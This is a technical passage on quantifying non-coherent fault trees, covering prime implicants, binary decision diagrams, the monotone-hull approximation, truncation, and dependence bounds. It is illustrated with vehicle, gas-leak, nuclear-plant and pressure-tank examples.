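An analyst who keeps all the negated events needs the full set of prime implicants. Expanding the tree may not produce them all, so the analyst applies the consensus law to pairs of products until it yields no new products.

Rauzy describes a method that does this one event at a time. For an event X, F1 is the tree when X has occurred and F0 is the tree when it has not. The prime implicants that do not involve X are those of F1·F0. The others are formed by combining X with each prime implicant of F1, and not-X with each prime implicant of F0, excluding any that are also prime implicants of F1·F0. For the invented vehicle, with V as X, F1 is A·P and F0 is A·T, so F1·F0 gives A·P·T, the prime implicant missing from the original expression.

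The number of prime implicants can grow roughly as 3ⁿ for n basic events, compared with 2ⁿ for the cut sets of a coherent tree. Andrews and Dunnett (2000) explain in *Event-Tree Analysis Using Binary Decision Diagrams* that the exact sum over combinations of prime implicants may also converge very slowly. When failures are rare, the terms for several cut sets occurring together soon become negligible. But successes have probabilities close to one, so multiplying by them hardly makes a term smaller. Commercial packages frequently use the coherent approximation instead.

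### Exact probabilities from a binary decision diagram

A binary decision diagram gives the exact probability without a list of either kind. It relies on the Shannon decomposition, which splits the tree according to whether an event X has occurred:

F = X·F1 + (not X)·F0

The two parts exclude each other, so their probabilities add up. If X is independent of the other events,

P(F) = P(X)·P(F1) + (1 − P(X))·P(F0)

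A program applies this to one event after another. It merges parts of the graph that are identical and removes any node whose two branches lead to the same place. For the vehicle, writing pA for the probability of A and so on, and starting with A and then V, the result is

P(F) = pA·[pV·pP + (1 − pV)·pT]

The negated event needs no special treatment, since every node already has one branch for failure and one for success.

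According to Rauzy, the calculation takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Building the graph is the hard part, because its size depends heavily on the order in which the program takes the events and in the worst case grows exponentially with their number. Jung reports that the method frequently fails for large nuclear models. Epstein and Rauzy, however, processed all 181 sequences of one such model and found that the usual method based on cut sets gave wrong results for a significant proportion of them. They caution against drawing definitive conclusions from a single test case.

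Some researchers have added a third branch to each node of the diagram. In *An Efficient Real-time Method of Analysis for Non-coherent Fault Trees*, Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews use it for cases where a component's state makes no difference, which is where the consensus law applies. The same diagram then yields both the prime implicants and the probability. Their method is intended for systems that update their forecast of a mission's success as components fail. Jung's diagram also has three branches, and can produce either the exact logic or the delete-term approximation. The vehicle's tree is far too small to need such methods.

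### The gas leak

The leaking gas pipe shows where the extra probability in the coherent approximation comes from. Let L mean that gas leaks, U that the isolation valve stays open, I that the ignition source beyond the valve is active, and R that the relief valve fails. The ignition source in front of the isolation valve is always present, so it needs no event.

explosion = L·U·I + L·(not U)·R

With each of the four events at 0.05, the exact probability is

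0.05·(0.05·0.05 + 0.95·0.05) = 0.0025

Striking out "not U" gives L·U·I + L·R, for which Jahanian calculates a probability of 0.00261875. The difference, 0.00011875, comes entirely from one state:

L·U·R·(not I)

In one state, gas leaks, the isolation valve stays open, the relief valve has failed and the ignition source is inactive. Nothing explodes, because the open valve keeps pressure from building up and nothing beyond it can ignite the gas. The approximation counts this state as an explosion because L and R both occur in it. The state has a probability of 0.05³·0.95 = 0.00011875, which makes the estimate 4.75% too high.

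An exact list of prime implicants also does not guarantee an exact probability. With Jahanian's figures, adding up the probabilities of the three prime implicants L·U·I, L·(not U)·R and L·R·I gives 0.002625, a slightly worse estimate than the exact probability of the hull. The prime implicants overlap, so the sum counts some states twice.

### The invented vehicle

In the tree for the vehicle, the only NOT gate is already directly above a basic event, and neither product is contradictory. All three procedures therefore turn

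F = A·V·P + A·(not V)·T

into

H = A·V·P + A·T

The "no miracles" rule produced this same expression, but the analyst now knows that it is the monotone hull of F and therefore an upper bound. It adds only one state to F, A·V·T·(not P), which is the vehicle's island of success, in which the monitor's silence prevents a rear-end collision.

The procedures would no longer agree if the detector and the monitor shared a camera. Let C be a camera failure, D the detector's own error and M the monitor's own error, so that A = C + D and V = C + M. The branch for the rear-end collision becomes

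T·(C + D)·not (C + M)

Treating the negated gate as certain gives C·T + D·T. The other two procedures give only D·T, which is correct because a vehicle with a failed camera gets no alarm from its monitor and so does not stop hard. A reader of the longer expression might wrongly conclude that a more reliable camera would prevent rear-end collisions.

Even the hull omits information an engineer may need. Suppose the detector and the monitor have both crashed in heavy traffic and the vehicle has to restart them one at a time. According to H, restarting the monitor first can only help. But the original tree shows that this would leave the vehicle in the state A·(not V), where every obstacle leads to a hard stop in front of whoever is behind, so the detector should be restarted first.

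H also does not show the island of success, so an analyst who uses H to calculate the probability should keep F for design and repair decisions.

### What truncation does to the bound

Large fault tree models have so many cut sets that programs usually discard those below some cut-off probability. This undermines the proof above, which relies on every product of F having a counterpart in H. If a program has discarded the counterpart, no remaining cut set covers the accident states that depended on it.

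Rauzy points out that the two approximations err in opposite directions. Replacing the tree with its minimal cut sets makes the estimate too high, and discarding some of the sets makes it too low. The example from *A Modern Fairy Tale* shows that either error can be larger. With a cut-off of 0.05 and all three events at 0.1, the cut set a·b has a probability of 0.01 and is discarded, leaving only c. Compared with F, the result omits the state in which only a and b occur and adds the one in which only a and c occur. These states are equally likely, so the result happens to equal the true value, 0.1. If b has a probability of 0.2 instead, the true value rises to 0.11 and the result, still 0.1, is too low. If b has a probability of 0.05, the true value is 0.095 and the result is too high.

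The same could happen with the vehicle. If a program discards A·V·P, only A·T remains. The calculated probability would then be too low whenever A·V·P·(not T), a collision with the obstacle when nobody is close behind, is more likely than the harmless state that the hull adds, as it always is on an empty road.

Ignoring many small cut sets can cause a large error. In an example from Epstein and Rauzy, a program keeps a thousand cut sets with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each and ignores a million with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ each. The sets it keeps add up to 10⁻⁶ and those it ignores add up to 10⁻⁵, so the reported figure is less than a tenth of what it should be.

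In the delete-term approximation, the result can be too low if the program shortens the list of cut sets for G1. Shortening the list for G2 is safe because it only leaves too many sets in the list for G1.

Truncating a binary decision diagram by the probability of its branches can also discard cut sets whose own probability is above the cut-off, because a branch's probability includes the chance that other events did not occur. Suppose that any one of 30 events is enough to cause the top event and that each has a probability of 0.1. The branch on which the first 29 have not occurred has a probability of 0.047. With a cut-off of 0.05, the program would drop the last event, although it is a cut set with a probability of 0.1. Such losses are more likely when failures are frequent, as they are in learned components.

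For small trees, an analyst can avoid the problem by not truncating. For larger ones, a program could restore the bound by summing the probability it discards and adding the total to the result.

### What different programs do

Programs differ in which of these methods they use by default, and the label "BDD" can be misleading. *FTA*, part of the documentation for the risk analysis program SCRAM, describes striking out negated events. SCRAM treats a negated event as always true unless the same set also contains the event itself, in which case it deletes the set. It calculates prime implicants only if the user sets an option.

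SAPHIRE, a program for nuclear risk assessment, uses the delete-term approximation by default. *Issues and Approaches Regarding Success Terms for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Models* (Knudsen, Smith and Calley, 2022) describes a setting that keeps the successes and compares it with the default on a small event tree. In one accident sequence, the default leaves a single cut set of three failures. With every basic event at 0.3, the cut set's probability is 0.027. A binary decision diagram gives the same answer, because it is exact only for the cut sets it receives and cannot restore what the program has already deleted. With the successes included, the probability is 0.00926.

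ASTRA, the European Commission's fault tree program, works in the opposite order. *ASTRA 3.x* (Contini and Matuzas, 2011) describes how the program builds its diagram from the original tree, calculates the exact probability, and only then removes the negated events to produce a readable list of cut sets. This order seems best for a tree of moderate size. But ASTRA also has an "Approximated" option, which removes any event that appears only in negated form before building the diagram, so the "exact" probability is then that of the simplified tree.

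FaultTree+ accepts NOT logic at any level of the tree, and Isograph's *Fault Tree Analysis in Reliability Workbench* explains that users can choose whether to keep successes in the results. Jung notes that some other programs treat "not x" as an event unrelated to x and remove the contradictions only after generating all the cut sets. If the tree contains many negated events, the number of sets can explode before this final step.

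An analyst who is unsure how a program handles negated events can test it on a tree with a known answer. For the gas leak tree with every event at a probability of 0.05, a result of 0.0025 indicates that the program kept the negation, and 0.00261875 indicates that it calculated the exact probability of the hull. A result of 0.002625 means that it added up the probabilities of either the hull's cut sets or the prime implicants, and the analyst can tell which from the list of sets. The analyst can also run Jung's example. If b·c appears among the cut sets, the program is treating negated gates as certain.

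## Checking the approximation when failures are frequent

The monotone hull never underestimates the probability, but it can greatly overestimate it. Deleting "not V" from a product treats the monitor's alarm as certain, which has little effect on the result if the monitor almost always works. We assume for now that all basic events are independent, so that the frequency of failures is the only difficulty.

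Let the invented vehicle's detector miss one obstacle in twenty (A = 0.05) and its monitor stay silent on 30% of those (V = 0.3). Half of the obstacles are in the vehicle's path (P = 0.5), and one time in ten another vehicle is too close behind (T = 0.1). Then

P(F) = 0.05·(0.3·0.5 + 0.7·0.1) = 0.011

P(H) = 0.05·(0.3·0.5 + 0.1 − 0.3·0.5·0.1) = 0.01175

The hull is 6.8% too high. The difference, 0.00075, is the probability of the vehicle's island of success, A·V·T·(not P).

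### A limit on the overestimate

The negated events alone set a limit on how far the hull can exceed the exact value. Let X be a negated event with probability q, and again let F1 be the tree when X has occurred and F0 the tree when it has not.

- The hull adds only states in which X has occurred, F0 is true and F1 is false. Their total probability is at most q·P(F0).
- F is true whenever X has not occurred and F0 is true, so P(F) is at least (1 − q)·P(F0).

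The added probability is therefore at most q/(1 − q) times P(F), which means that

P(H) ≤ P(F) / (1 − q)

An analyst can remove negated events one at a time, and each removal multiplies the result by at most 1/(1 − q), where q is the probability of the event being negated. Removing forty events with q = 0.001 raises the result by at most about 4%, but removing ten with q = 0.3 can multiply it by about 35.

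For the vehicle, the limit is 1/0.7, or 43% above the exact value. The actual error is much smaller because most of its accidents are collisions with the obstacle, which require the monitor to be silent. The small accident sequence from Jung does reach the limit, because every product in it contains both "not c" and "not d":

| Probability of every event | Exact value | Hull | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
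| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.0154 | 0.0190 | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0938 | 0.375 | 300% |
| 0.9 | 0.00891 | 0.891 | 9,900% |

The exact probability falls in the last row because the accident requires c and d not to occur, and at 0.9 they usually do. Both columns account fully for overlaps between products, so the whole difference comes from the deleted successes. *Probability subtraction method for accurate quantification of seismic multi-unit probabilistic safety assessment* (Park and Jung, 2020) works through a second example, with one negated event. The overestimate in that example is 11.1% when every event has probability 0.1 and 100% at 0.5, again exactly at the limit.

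Adding up cut set probabilities introduces a separate error, which affects coherent trees too. In a system that fails when any three of its six components fail, each with probability 0.1, the exact probability is 0.01585 and the rare-event sum is 0.02. Epstein and Rauzy, who give this example, consider the usual approximations unreliable once basic event probabilities exceed about 0.01, a much stricter limit than the 0.1 in NASA's handbook. The two errors can compound. In the last row of Jung's table, the rare-event sum for the hull is 1.62, which is impossible for a probability.

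### Why earthquake models exposed the problem

Most failures in a nuclear plant model are rare, so for a long time analysts could ignore successes with little loss of accuracy. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2026) explain in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities* that earthquake models are different. Analysts take an existing plant model and give its components an additional way to fail, with a probability that depends on how strongly the ground shakes. They divide earthquakes into bands by peak ground acceleration and calculate each band separately.

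A very strong earthquake is rare, but its frequency enters the calculation only once, as a multiplier. The failure probabilities are conditional on the earthquake having happened, and they approach one in the strongest bands. The same likely failures also appear in many cut sets, which increases the error from summing their probabilities.

Knudsen and colleagues demonstrate the effect on the small event tree mentioned earlier, in which every basic event has a probability of 0.3 and the initiating event happens once a year. The default method gives a total accident frequency of 0.944 per year, against an exact 0.710. One of the three accident sequences contains no successes and contributes 0.554 under both methods. All of the error comes from the other two, for which the default total is 2.5 times the exact total.

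In their more realistic plant model, allowing for successes lowers the total by 1% for losses of offsite power and by 23% for earthquakes. Almost all of the reduction for earthquakes comes from one of the six bands, at 0.87 g, and the two stronger bands barely change. The frequency of failures is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error unless the analyst also looks at where successes enter the sequences.

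Zvoncek and Nusbaumer (2018) report a larger change in *Comparison of MCUB and MCS BDD Fault Tree Solution Algorithms*, where a new calculation reduced the estimated core damage frequency of the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland by 33.5%. The contribution from earthquakes fell by 43.2%, and the contribution from transients (disturbances to normal operation) fell by 5.5%. These figures overstate the effect of accounting for successes, because the new calculation also replaced the minimal-cut upper bound with a binary decision diagram for most of the cut sets.

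Failures can also be likely without an earthquake. When Leibstadt is shut down or at low power, the new method reduces the estimated risk from fires by 65.8%. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer attribute this reduction to human errors and to the time an important safety system spends in planned maintenance.

The total can also be accurate when the estimates for individual sequences are not. *A hybrid approach of partially applying BDD for seismic PSA quantification* (Han, 2024) compares a conventional calculation with a billion simulated trials for an earthquake of 1.22 g. The calculation makes one sequence 2.7 times too likely, but its total is only 1% too high because almost all of it comes from three sequences that Han had solved exactly. For an earthquake half as strong, with component failure probabilities of around 0.04 or less, the estimate for the same sequence is 12% too high.

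Epstein and Rauzy compared the conventional method's results with exact values for 181 accident sequences from their model of the loss of offsite power at a Japanese nuclear plant. The largest sequences have about 1,700 basic events. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007), Epstein told an advisory committee that the conventional method overestimated 128 of the sequences and underestimated the other 53, nine of them by 50% to 100%. It also ranked the sequences in the wrong order.

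Deleting successes cannot explain the underestimates, which Epstein attributed to truncation. Epstein named the rare-event approximation as one cause of the overestimates. When a committee member asked whether the largest errors were in sequences so unlikely that they hardly mattered, Epstein could not remember. The comparison is good evidence against trusting the conventional method as a whole, but it does not measure how much of the error came from negated events.

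### Error rates of learned components

Learned components resemble the equipment in an earthquake model in one respect. Their error rates are conditional on a demand, such as an obstacle in the road, and can be high even if the demand itself is rare. The limit derived above shows how much a given error rate can matter when an accident requires the component to work:

| Component that has to work | Probability that it fails | Largest possible overestimate |
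|---|---|---|
| Valve in Jahanian's shutdown function | 0.0066 | 0.7% |
| Invented detector by day | 0.02 | 2% |
| Detector that just meets Pai's requirement, on one image | 0.1 | 11% |
| Invented monitor, on obstacles the detector has missed | 0.195 | 24% |
| Invented detector at night | 0.3 | 43% |

These figures can depend heavily on what counts as a demand. Pai's figure of 0.1 is for a single image. If the demand is a whole approach to a sign and misses are independent, failure is so rare that deleting the success hardly affects the result. But if the detector misses either all the images or none, the overestimate can still reach 11%.

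With one negated event, the hull's estimate is within a factor of two of the exact probability even if the component is poor, which may be acceptable for a rough upper bound. The error can be larger with several negated events. If an accident requires six learned functions to work and each fails on 30% of demands, the estimate can be 8.5 times too high. If each fails on 10%, it can be 1.9 times too high.

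The analyst should calculate the limit separately for conditions such as night or snow, because an average rate for the whole route is not enough to check the approximation.

### Design comparisons and importance rankings

An overestimate can make an engineer choose the worse of two designs, even though it may look harmless when the only question is whether a design meets a target. Suppose a rival to the invented vehicle has a coherent tree and an exact accident probability of 0.0115 per demand. The hull gives the invented vehicle a probability of 0.01175, which makes it look worse than its rival, although its true probability of 0.011 is lower.

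The hull can even get the direction of a change wrong. Imagine a road on which most obstacles stand beside the lane, so that P is 0.05 and not 0.5. An engineer then improves the monitor so that it stays silent on 10% of the obstacles the detector misses, down from 30%:

| | Monitor silent on 30% | Monitor silent on 10% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.00425 | 0.00475 | +12% |
| Hull | 0.005675 | 0.005225 | −8% |

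The improved monitor causes more rear-end collisions than the number of obstacle collisions it prevents. Both hull figures are valid upper bounds, but comparing them would lead an analyst to make the wrong change. When the events are independent, a more sensitive monitor helps this vehicle only if P is more likely than T. The hull cannot show this because it is a coherent tree, and in a coherent tree, reducing the probability of a failure never makes the top event more likely.

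The same distortion affects importance measures, which analysts use to decide which components to focus on. One of them, Birnbaum importance, is the top-event probability if a basic event is certain minus the top-event probability if that event is impossible. With the original figures, where P is 0.5, the hull makes the importance of T 21% too high, V 12.5% too high and P 10% too low, though the ranking happens to stay the same. On the road with few obstacles in the lane, the true importance of V is negative, at −0.0025, while the hull gives +0.00225.

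Another measure, the risk increase factor, is the top-event probability when a component is certain to fail, divided by the normal top-event probability. Wang, Bäckström and Krcal (2014) describe in *Quantification of MCS with BDD, Accuracy and Inclusion of Success* how the usual calculation overestimates it. Suppose the minimal cut sets are {a, b} and {a, c}, and a and c each have a probability of 0.3. If b is certain to fail, the first set shrinks to {a} and makes the second redundant. A program that does not remove the second set will calculate a top-event probability of 0.363 instead of the correct 0.3.

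At Leibstadt, the new calculation reduced earthquakes' share of the core damage frequency from 63.0% to 51.8% and raised winds' share from 10.4% to 12.8%. A plant that divided its safety budget according to the old shares would have spent too much on earthquakes.

### Ways to restore the successes

For a tree as small as the vehicle's, a binary decision diagram built from the original logic gives the exact probability with very little computation. Large models need a compromise between accuracy and computing resources. Epstein told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission committee in 2007 that Nusbaumer had solved a very large fault tree for the Leibstadt plant exactly, without truncation. But the plant's 2018 comparison started from a truncated list of cut sets, and limited memory forced a coarser setting for earthquakes than for other hazards. Bäckström and colleagues describe a program that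 automatically applies the minimal-cut upper bound to more of the list when it reaches its memory limit.

Ternary diagrams could make exact logic feasible for larger trees. On an earthquake model with 19,096 basic events, Jung's ternary program took 15 seconds and an older program took 107, but both used the delete-term approximation, as they did in all of Jung's timings for large models. The timings therefore show that the ternary program is fast, but not that it can keep the successes in a model of that size. Jung also has to convert the ternary diagram into a binary one to obtain the exact probability.

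Knudsen and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation. The program finds the cut sets in the usual way, then multiplies the probability of each by the probability that all the systems required to work in that sequence do work. On their small event tree, this lowers the total from 0.944 to 0.723, within 2% of the exact 0.710.

If basic events are independent, the corrected value is still an upper bound. An additional failure can never prevent the failure part of a sequence or bring about the success part, so the probability that both parts occur is at most the product of their probabilities.

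The correction works less well when the two parts share components. Wang and colleagues consider two components that fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5. The probability that exactly one fails is 0.5. Leaving out successes gives 0.55, and the correction gives 0.525. The corrected calculation uses the overall 95% chance that the two do not both fail, but once the first has failed, that chance falls to 50%, the chance that the second works.

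The same weakness appears in their full-scale model. For one important sequence, the correction lowers the estimate only from 1.15 to 1.11 per 100,000 years, while a method based on decision diagrams gives 0.825. That method builds one diagram for the failures and another for the successes, then merges them so that shared components have the same state in both.

Rounding can make the correction fail. If a program rounds a failure probability of 0.99999 up to one, the success probability becomes zero and the whole sequence disappears. Knudsen and colleagues avoided this by calculating the affected values to more digits in a spreadsheet.

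Park and Jung's subtraction method removes the negation by using the identity

P(G1·(not G2)) = P(G1) − P(G1·G2)

For the vehicle's rear-end collisions, this gives P(A·T) − P(A·V·T) = 0.005 − 0.0015 = 0.0035, which is exact. Both terms are coherent, so ordinary software can handle them. But the analyst has to calculate the second term accurately, because overestimating it makes the result too low. The number of terms also grows quickly. Park and Jung examine which combinations of reactors at one site would suffer core damage, and three reactors already have seven combinations.

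| Method | Accuracy with independent events | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Binary decision diagram of the original tree | Exact | May exceed memory in large models |
| Ternary diagram without the delete-term approximation | Exact after conversion | Unproven for large models |
| Success-probability correction | Upper bound, loose if the failure and success parts share components | Low |
| Separate failure and success diagrams | Close to exact, apart from truncation | Moderate |
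| Subtraction | Exact if both terms are | Many terms when there are many combinations |

Han combines two of these ideas by converting only the most important part of each large branch into a decision diagram. For the 1.22 g earthquake, this brings the results to within about 2% of the simulated values for every sequence that the simulation could estimate reliably.

The minimal-cut formula can underestimate the true probability when the list of cut sets includes negated events. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer analyse a tree of the form C + X·A + (not X)·B in which every event has probability 0.2. The exact probability of the tree is 0.360 and the hull gives 0.386, but the minimal-cut formula with "not X" included gives 0.355. That is 1.4% too low, a far larger error than in the gas pipe example. Han advises using the rare-event sum for such lists, since it cannot fall below the true probability.

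A useful check for an event tree is to add up the frequencies of all its sequences, including those that end safely. The total should equal the frequency of the initiating event, since exactly one sequence follows each occurrence. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, the initiating event happens 0.204 times a year. The two calculations that include successes give a total of 0.204, and the one that ignores them gives 0.259.

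### Accidents per hour

All these results concern the probability that a combination of events is present. Some safety targets instead limit the number of accidents per hour, and the hull is not necessarily an upper bound on that number. The hull is true whenever F is true, but F may start and stop many times while the hull stays true.

Suppose the vehicle is driving beside a long row of parked cars with another vehicle close behind and nothing in its path. F then reduces to A·(not V) and the hull reduces to A. Suppose also that A and V are conditions that last for some time. Dirt blinds the detector once every ten hours on average, for half an hour each time, so A is present 5% of the time. The monitor is silent 30% of the time and starts a new alarm 20 times an hour.

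A·(not V) can begin in two ways. The detector may go blind while the monitor is raising the alarm, or the monitor may start an alarm while the detector is already blind:

starts of F per hour = 0.1·0.7 + 0.05·20 = 1.07

starts of the hull per hour = 0.1

The hull is present 5% of the time and F only 3.5%, so the bound on probability holds. But F begins more than ten times as often as the hull. If each new alarm makes the vehicle brake hard in front of another vehicle, counting only the starts of the hull will miss most of the dangerous stops.

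This problem remains if the analyst uses binary decision diagrams only to calculate a probability. To count the starts of F directly, the analyst has to include recoveries as well as failures, because in this tree an accident can begin when the monitor recovers from silence.

Nuclear analysts usually avoid the difficulty by multiplying the frequency of an initiating event by the probability of core damage given that event. The same approach works for the vehicle if each obstacle is one demand and can lead to at most one accident. With 20 obstacles an hour, the earlier hull probability of 0.01175 gives an upper bound of 0.235 accidents per hour. But the analyst then has to define V for the whole encounter with an obstacle. A monitor that is silent at first and raises the alarm two seconds later counts as silent under the definition of V used so far, although it may still make the vehicle stop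 hard.

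## Checking the approximation when failures are dependent

Suppose that dirt or darkness often spoils the view of both learned components in the invented vehicle. The monitor still stays silent on 30% of all obstacles, but on the obstacles that the detector misses, it stays silent 80% of the time. The other figures stay as they were (A = 0.05, P = 0.5 and T = 0.1), and P and T are independent of each other and of everything else. The true probability of an accident is then

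P(F) = 0.05·(0.8·0.5 + 0.2·0.1) = 0.021

An analyst who words V as the *Fault Tree Handbook* advises will test the monitor on the obstacles that the detector missed and get the 80% figure. An analyst who tests the monitor separately will have only the 30% figure. Entering 30% in the hull gives 0.01175, as in the independent case. This is not an upper bound, because it is little more than half the true probability.

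### Where the error comes from

The hull is not to blame. Replacing F with H = A·V·P + A·T only adds states, so P(F) ≤ P(H) whatever probabilities the states have. With the true dependence between A and V,

P(H) = 0.05·(0.8·0.5 + 0.1 − 0.8·0.5·0.1) = 0.023

which is above 0.021, as it has to be. The error comes from multiplying the marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each event taken by itself. The product for A and V is 0.05·0.3 = 0.015, while their joint probability, the probability that both occur, is 0.05·0.8 = 0.04.

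Andrews and Tolo, in *Next Generation Fault Tree Analysis Methods*, call independence a fundamental requirement of conventional fault tree analysis and conclude that the method is not appropriate for systems with dependencies. Their examples include two pumps that share a load, so that the failure of one strains the other, and failed parts that wait for the same repair team. Their conclusion is right about the usual arithmetic but would be wrong about the logic, because the cut sets and the hull are the same however the failures are related. Jahanian also multiplies the probabilities within a cut set, citing independence.

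A binary decision diagram does not account for dependence by itself. It keeps the negated event, but if the analyst gives it marginal probabilities, it returns 0.011 for the vehicle, which is even lower than the hull's figure. To get 0.021, the program has to use 0.8 as the probability of V on the branch where A has occurred. Descriptions of these diagrams as "exact" refer to the logic, and to the probability only if the events are independent.

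One might hope that the hull's overestimate would absorb some dependence. It does, but very little. If v is the probability that the monitor is silent on an obstacle that the detector has missed, then

P(F) = 0.005 + 0.02·v

This reaches 0.01175 when v is 0.3375. The hull with multiplied marginals is therefore too low if the monitor is silent on more than about 34% of the missed obstacles, compared with 30% of obstacles in general.

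Correlation coefficients make such a dependence look harmless. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, use a formula that adds a correction to the product:

P(A·V) = pA·pV + ρ·√(pA·(1 − pA)·pV·(1 − pV))

Here ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two events. For the vehicle, silence on 80% of the missed obstacles corresponds to a correlation of 0.25, and silence on 34% to about 0.02. A correlation of 0.25 multiplies the joint probability by 2.7, although many people would call it weak.

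The correlation scale is misleading because two events with different probabilities cannot have a correlation of 1. Even if the monitor raised no alarm for any obstacle that the detector missed, the correlation would be only 0.35. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues show that ignoring such limits can produce a negative probability. For events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the correlation must lie between −0.33 and 0.76, and entering −1 in the formula gives a joint probability of −0.123.

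### Bounds that need the true joint probabilities

The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, even when the events are dependent. The rare-event sum is therefore still an upper bound if the analyst uses the true joint probability of each cut set. For the vehicle, A·V·P has a probability of 0.04·0.5 = 0.02 and A·T has 0.005, so the sum is 0.025.

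The minimal-cut upper bound, 1 − ∏(1 − Qi), needs one more condition. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, extended the earlier proof for independent components to components that are "associated". If x is again the state of the components, their failures are associated when

Cov(f(x), g(x)) ≥ 0

for every pair of functions f and g that never decrease when another failure occurs. Cov is the covariance, the mean of the product minus the product of the means. In plain terms, no two measures of how badly things are going may tend to move in opposite directions.

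Nobody could check every such pair of functions, but Esary and colleagues prove some rules that help:

- Independent failures are associated.
- Two failures are associated if they occur together at least as often as the product of their probabilities.
- If two groups of failures are each associated and the groups are independent of each other, all the failures together are associated.
- Functions of associated failures that never decrease when another failure occurs are associated too.

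In the vehicle, A and V are associated because 0.04 is more than 0.015. P and T are independent of them and of each other, so all four events are associated.

An additional failure can complete a cut set but never undo one, so by the last rule the cut sets are associated. For associated events, the probability that none occurs is at least the product of their probabilities of not occurring, here ∏(1 − Qi). The hull occurs exactly when at least one cut set does, so its probability is at most 1 − ∏(1 − Qi), which proves the bound. For the vehicle, the bound is 1 − 0.98·0.995 = 0.0249.

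Checking failures in pairs is not enough when there are three or more. For example, suppose events X, Y and Z each have probability 0.5, and either none or exactly two of them occur, with all four possibilities equally likely. Any two of the events are independent. But if the cut sets are {X, Y} and {Z}, the true probability of the top event is 0.75, and the minimal-cut formula gives 0.625 even with the correct joint probability of 0.25 for {X, Y}. The plain sum gives 0.75. An analyst who has reason to doubt association should use the sum, which usually loses little accuracy.

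The 1966 theorem also covers periods of time and repairable components, such as those with constant failure and repair rates. This helps with one of the difficulties over accidents per hour. F is true only when the hull is true, so the probability of at least one accident on a drive is at most the probability that the hull becomes true at least once. The hull does not limit the number of accidents on a drive, because F can become true more often than the hull does.

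All these bounds use the joint probability of each cut set. In *STK3405*, a University of Oslo course, Huseby and Dahl prove the minimal-cut bound with multiplied marginal probabilities only for independent components. For associated components, they show that the product of the marginals is a lower bound on a cut set's probability. Multiplying the marginals for A·V·P therefore gives a lower bound of 0.0075, while the true probability is 0.02.

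Huseby and Dahl also give an upper limit for associated components that needs only the marginal probabilities. It uses path sets, which are sets of events that prevent the top event if none of them occurs. The hull has the path sets {A}, {V, T} and {P, T}. For each path set, one minus the product of its events' probabilities of not occurring is an upper limit on P(H), and the analyst takes the lowest. The path set {A} gives 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. This limit is valid but loose, since it amounts to treating every missed obstacle as an accident.

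### When nobody knows the dependence

An analyst may have error rates for the detector and the monitor from separate tests and no data on how often they err together. In 1935 Fréchet published limits that hold for any dependence. For n events with probabilities p1 to pn,

max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all occur) ≤ min(p1, …, pn)

The upper limit is the probability of the least likely event in the combination, because the events cannot all occur together more often than that one occurs. Jahanian derives the same limit for cut sets from the product formula, but the limit does not depend on that formula.

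If only the dependence between A and V is unknown, the probability of A·V is at most that of A, which is 0.05. The probability of A·V·P is then at most 0.025. Adding 0.005 for A·T gives an upper bound of 0.03.

It may also be wrong to assume that road conditions are independent of the learned components' errors. For example, the detector may do worst at dusk in winter, just when traffic behind the vehicle is heaviest. If a following vehicle were too close for 30% of the missed obstacles instead of 10%, A·T would have a probability of 0.015 instead of 0.005. Without any assumptions about dependence, each of the two cut sets has a probability of at most 0.05, which limits their sum to 0.1. But both contain A, and no accident happens without a miss, so the top event also has a probability of at most 0.05. This limit can't be lowered without further assumptions, because the monitor might be silent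 on every missed obstacle and all of those obstacles might be in the vehicle's path.

| Calculation for the vehicle | Dependence between events | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original tree | True | 0.021 |
| Hull | True | 0.023 |
| Minimal-cut upper bound | True | 0.0249 |
| Sum over cut sets | True | 0.025 |
| Sum over cut sets | Unknown between A and V | 0.03 |
| Cap on the top event | Unknown between all events | 0.05 |
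| Original tree | Ignored | 0.011 |
| Hull | Ignored | 0.01175 |
| Sum over cut sets | Ignored | 0.0125 |

The last three figures are all well below the true probability. When the analyst ignores the dependence, the result is about 0.01 too low, but switching between approximations changes it by at most 0.0015.

Knowing only that the two components tend to fail together raises the lower limit for A·V from 0 to the product, 0.015, but leaves the upper limit at 0.05. To lower the upper limit, the analyst needs evidence about how strong the dependence is.

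The limits can be very wide when the individual failures are rare. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues recalculate the *Fault Tree Handbook*'s tree for a pressure tank, using a range for each component's failure probability. The tank ruptures if the tank itself is faulty, if a certain relay fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with any of three other parts. The probability of a rupture is between 2.95 and 4.05 in 100,000 if the failures are independent, and between 2.5 and 19 in 100,000 if their dependence is unknown.

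Nearly all the increase in the upper limit comes from the one redundant part of the design. If failures are independent, the pressure switch and one of its three partners fail together at most about 3 times in 100 million. If the dependence is unknown, the limit is the pressure switch's own failure probability, 15 in 100,000. The single failures contribute 4.05 in 100,000 either way.

A second version of the calculation uses confidence distributions for the relays to assess how likely the tank is to meet a target of one rupture in 10,000 demands. This probability is at least 0.969 if failures are independent, but it can be anything from 0 to 1 if their dependence is unknown.

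For learned components, the gap between the Fréchet limit and the product is usually smaller in relative terms because they fail more often. The limit for A·V is only 3.3 times the product, compared with a thousand times for two hardware failures with a probability of 0.001 each. Fréchet limits are therefore more useful for learned components than for relays, although the resulting probability may still be too high to meet a safety target.

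Dependence between errors is easy to confuse with dependence between the estimates of their rates, which can occur even when the errors themselves are independent. For example, an analyst may be unsure whether a test set was too easy. If it was representative, the detector misses 2% of obstacles and the monitor 10%. If it was too easy, the figures are 8% and 50%. If the two cases are equally likely, the average rates are again 0.05 and 0.3, but the average of the two products is 0.021, while the product of the averages is 0.015.

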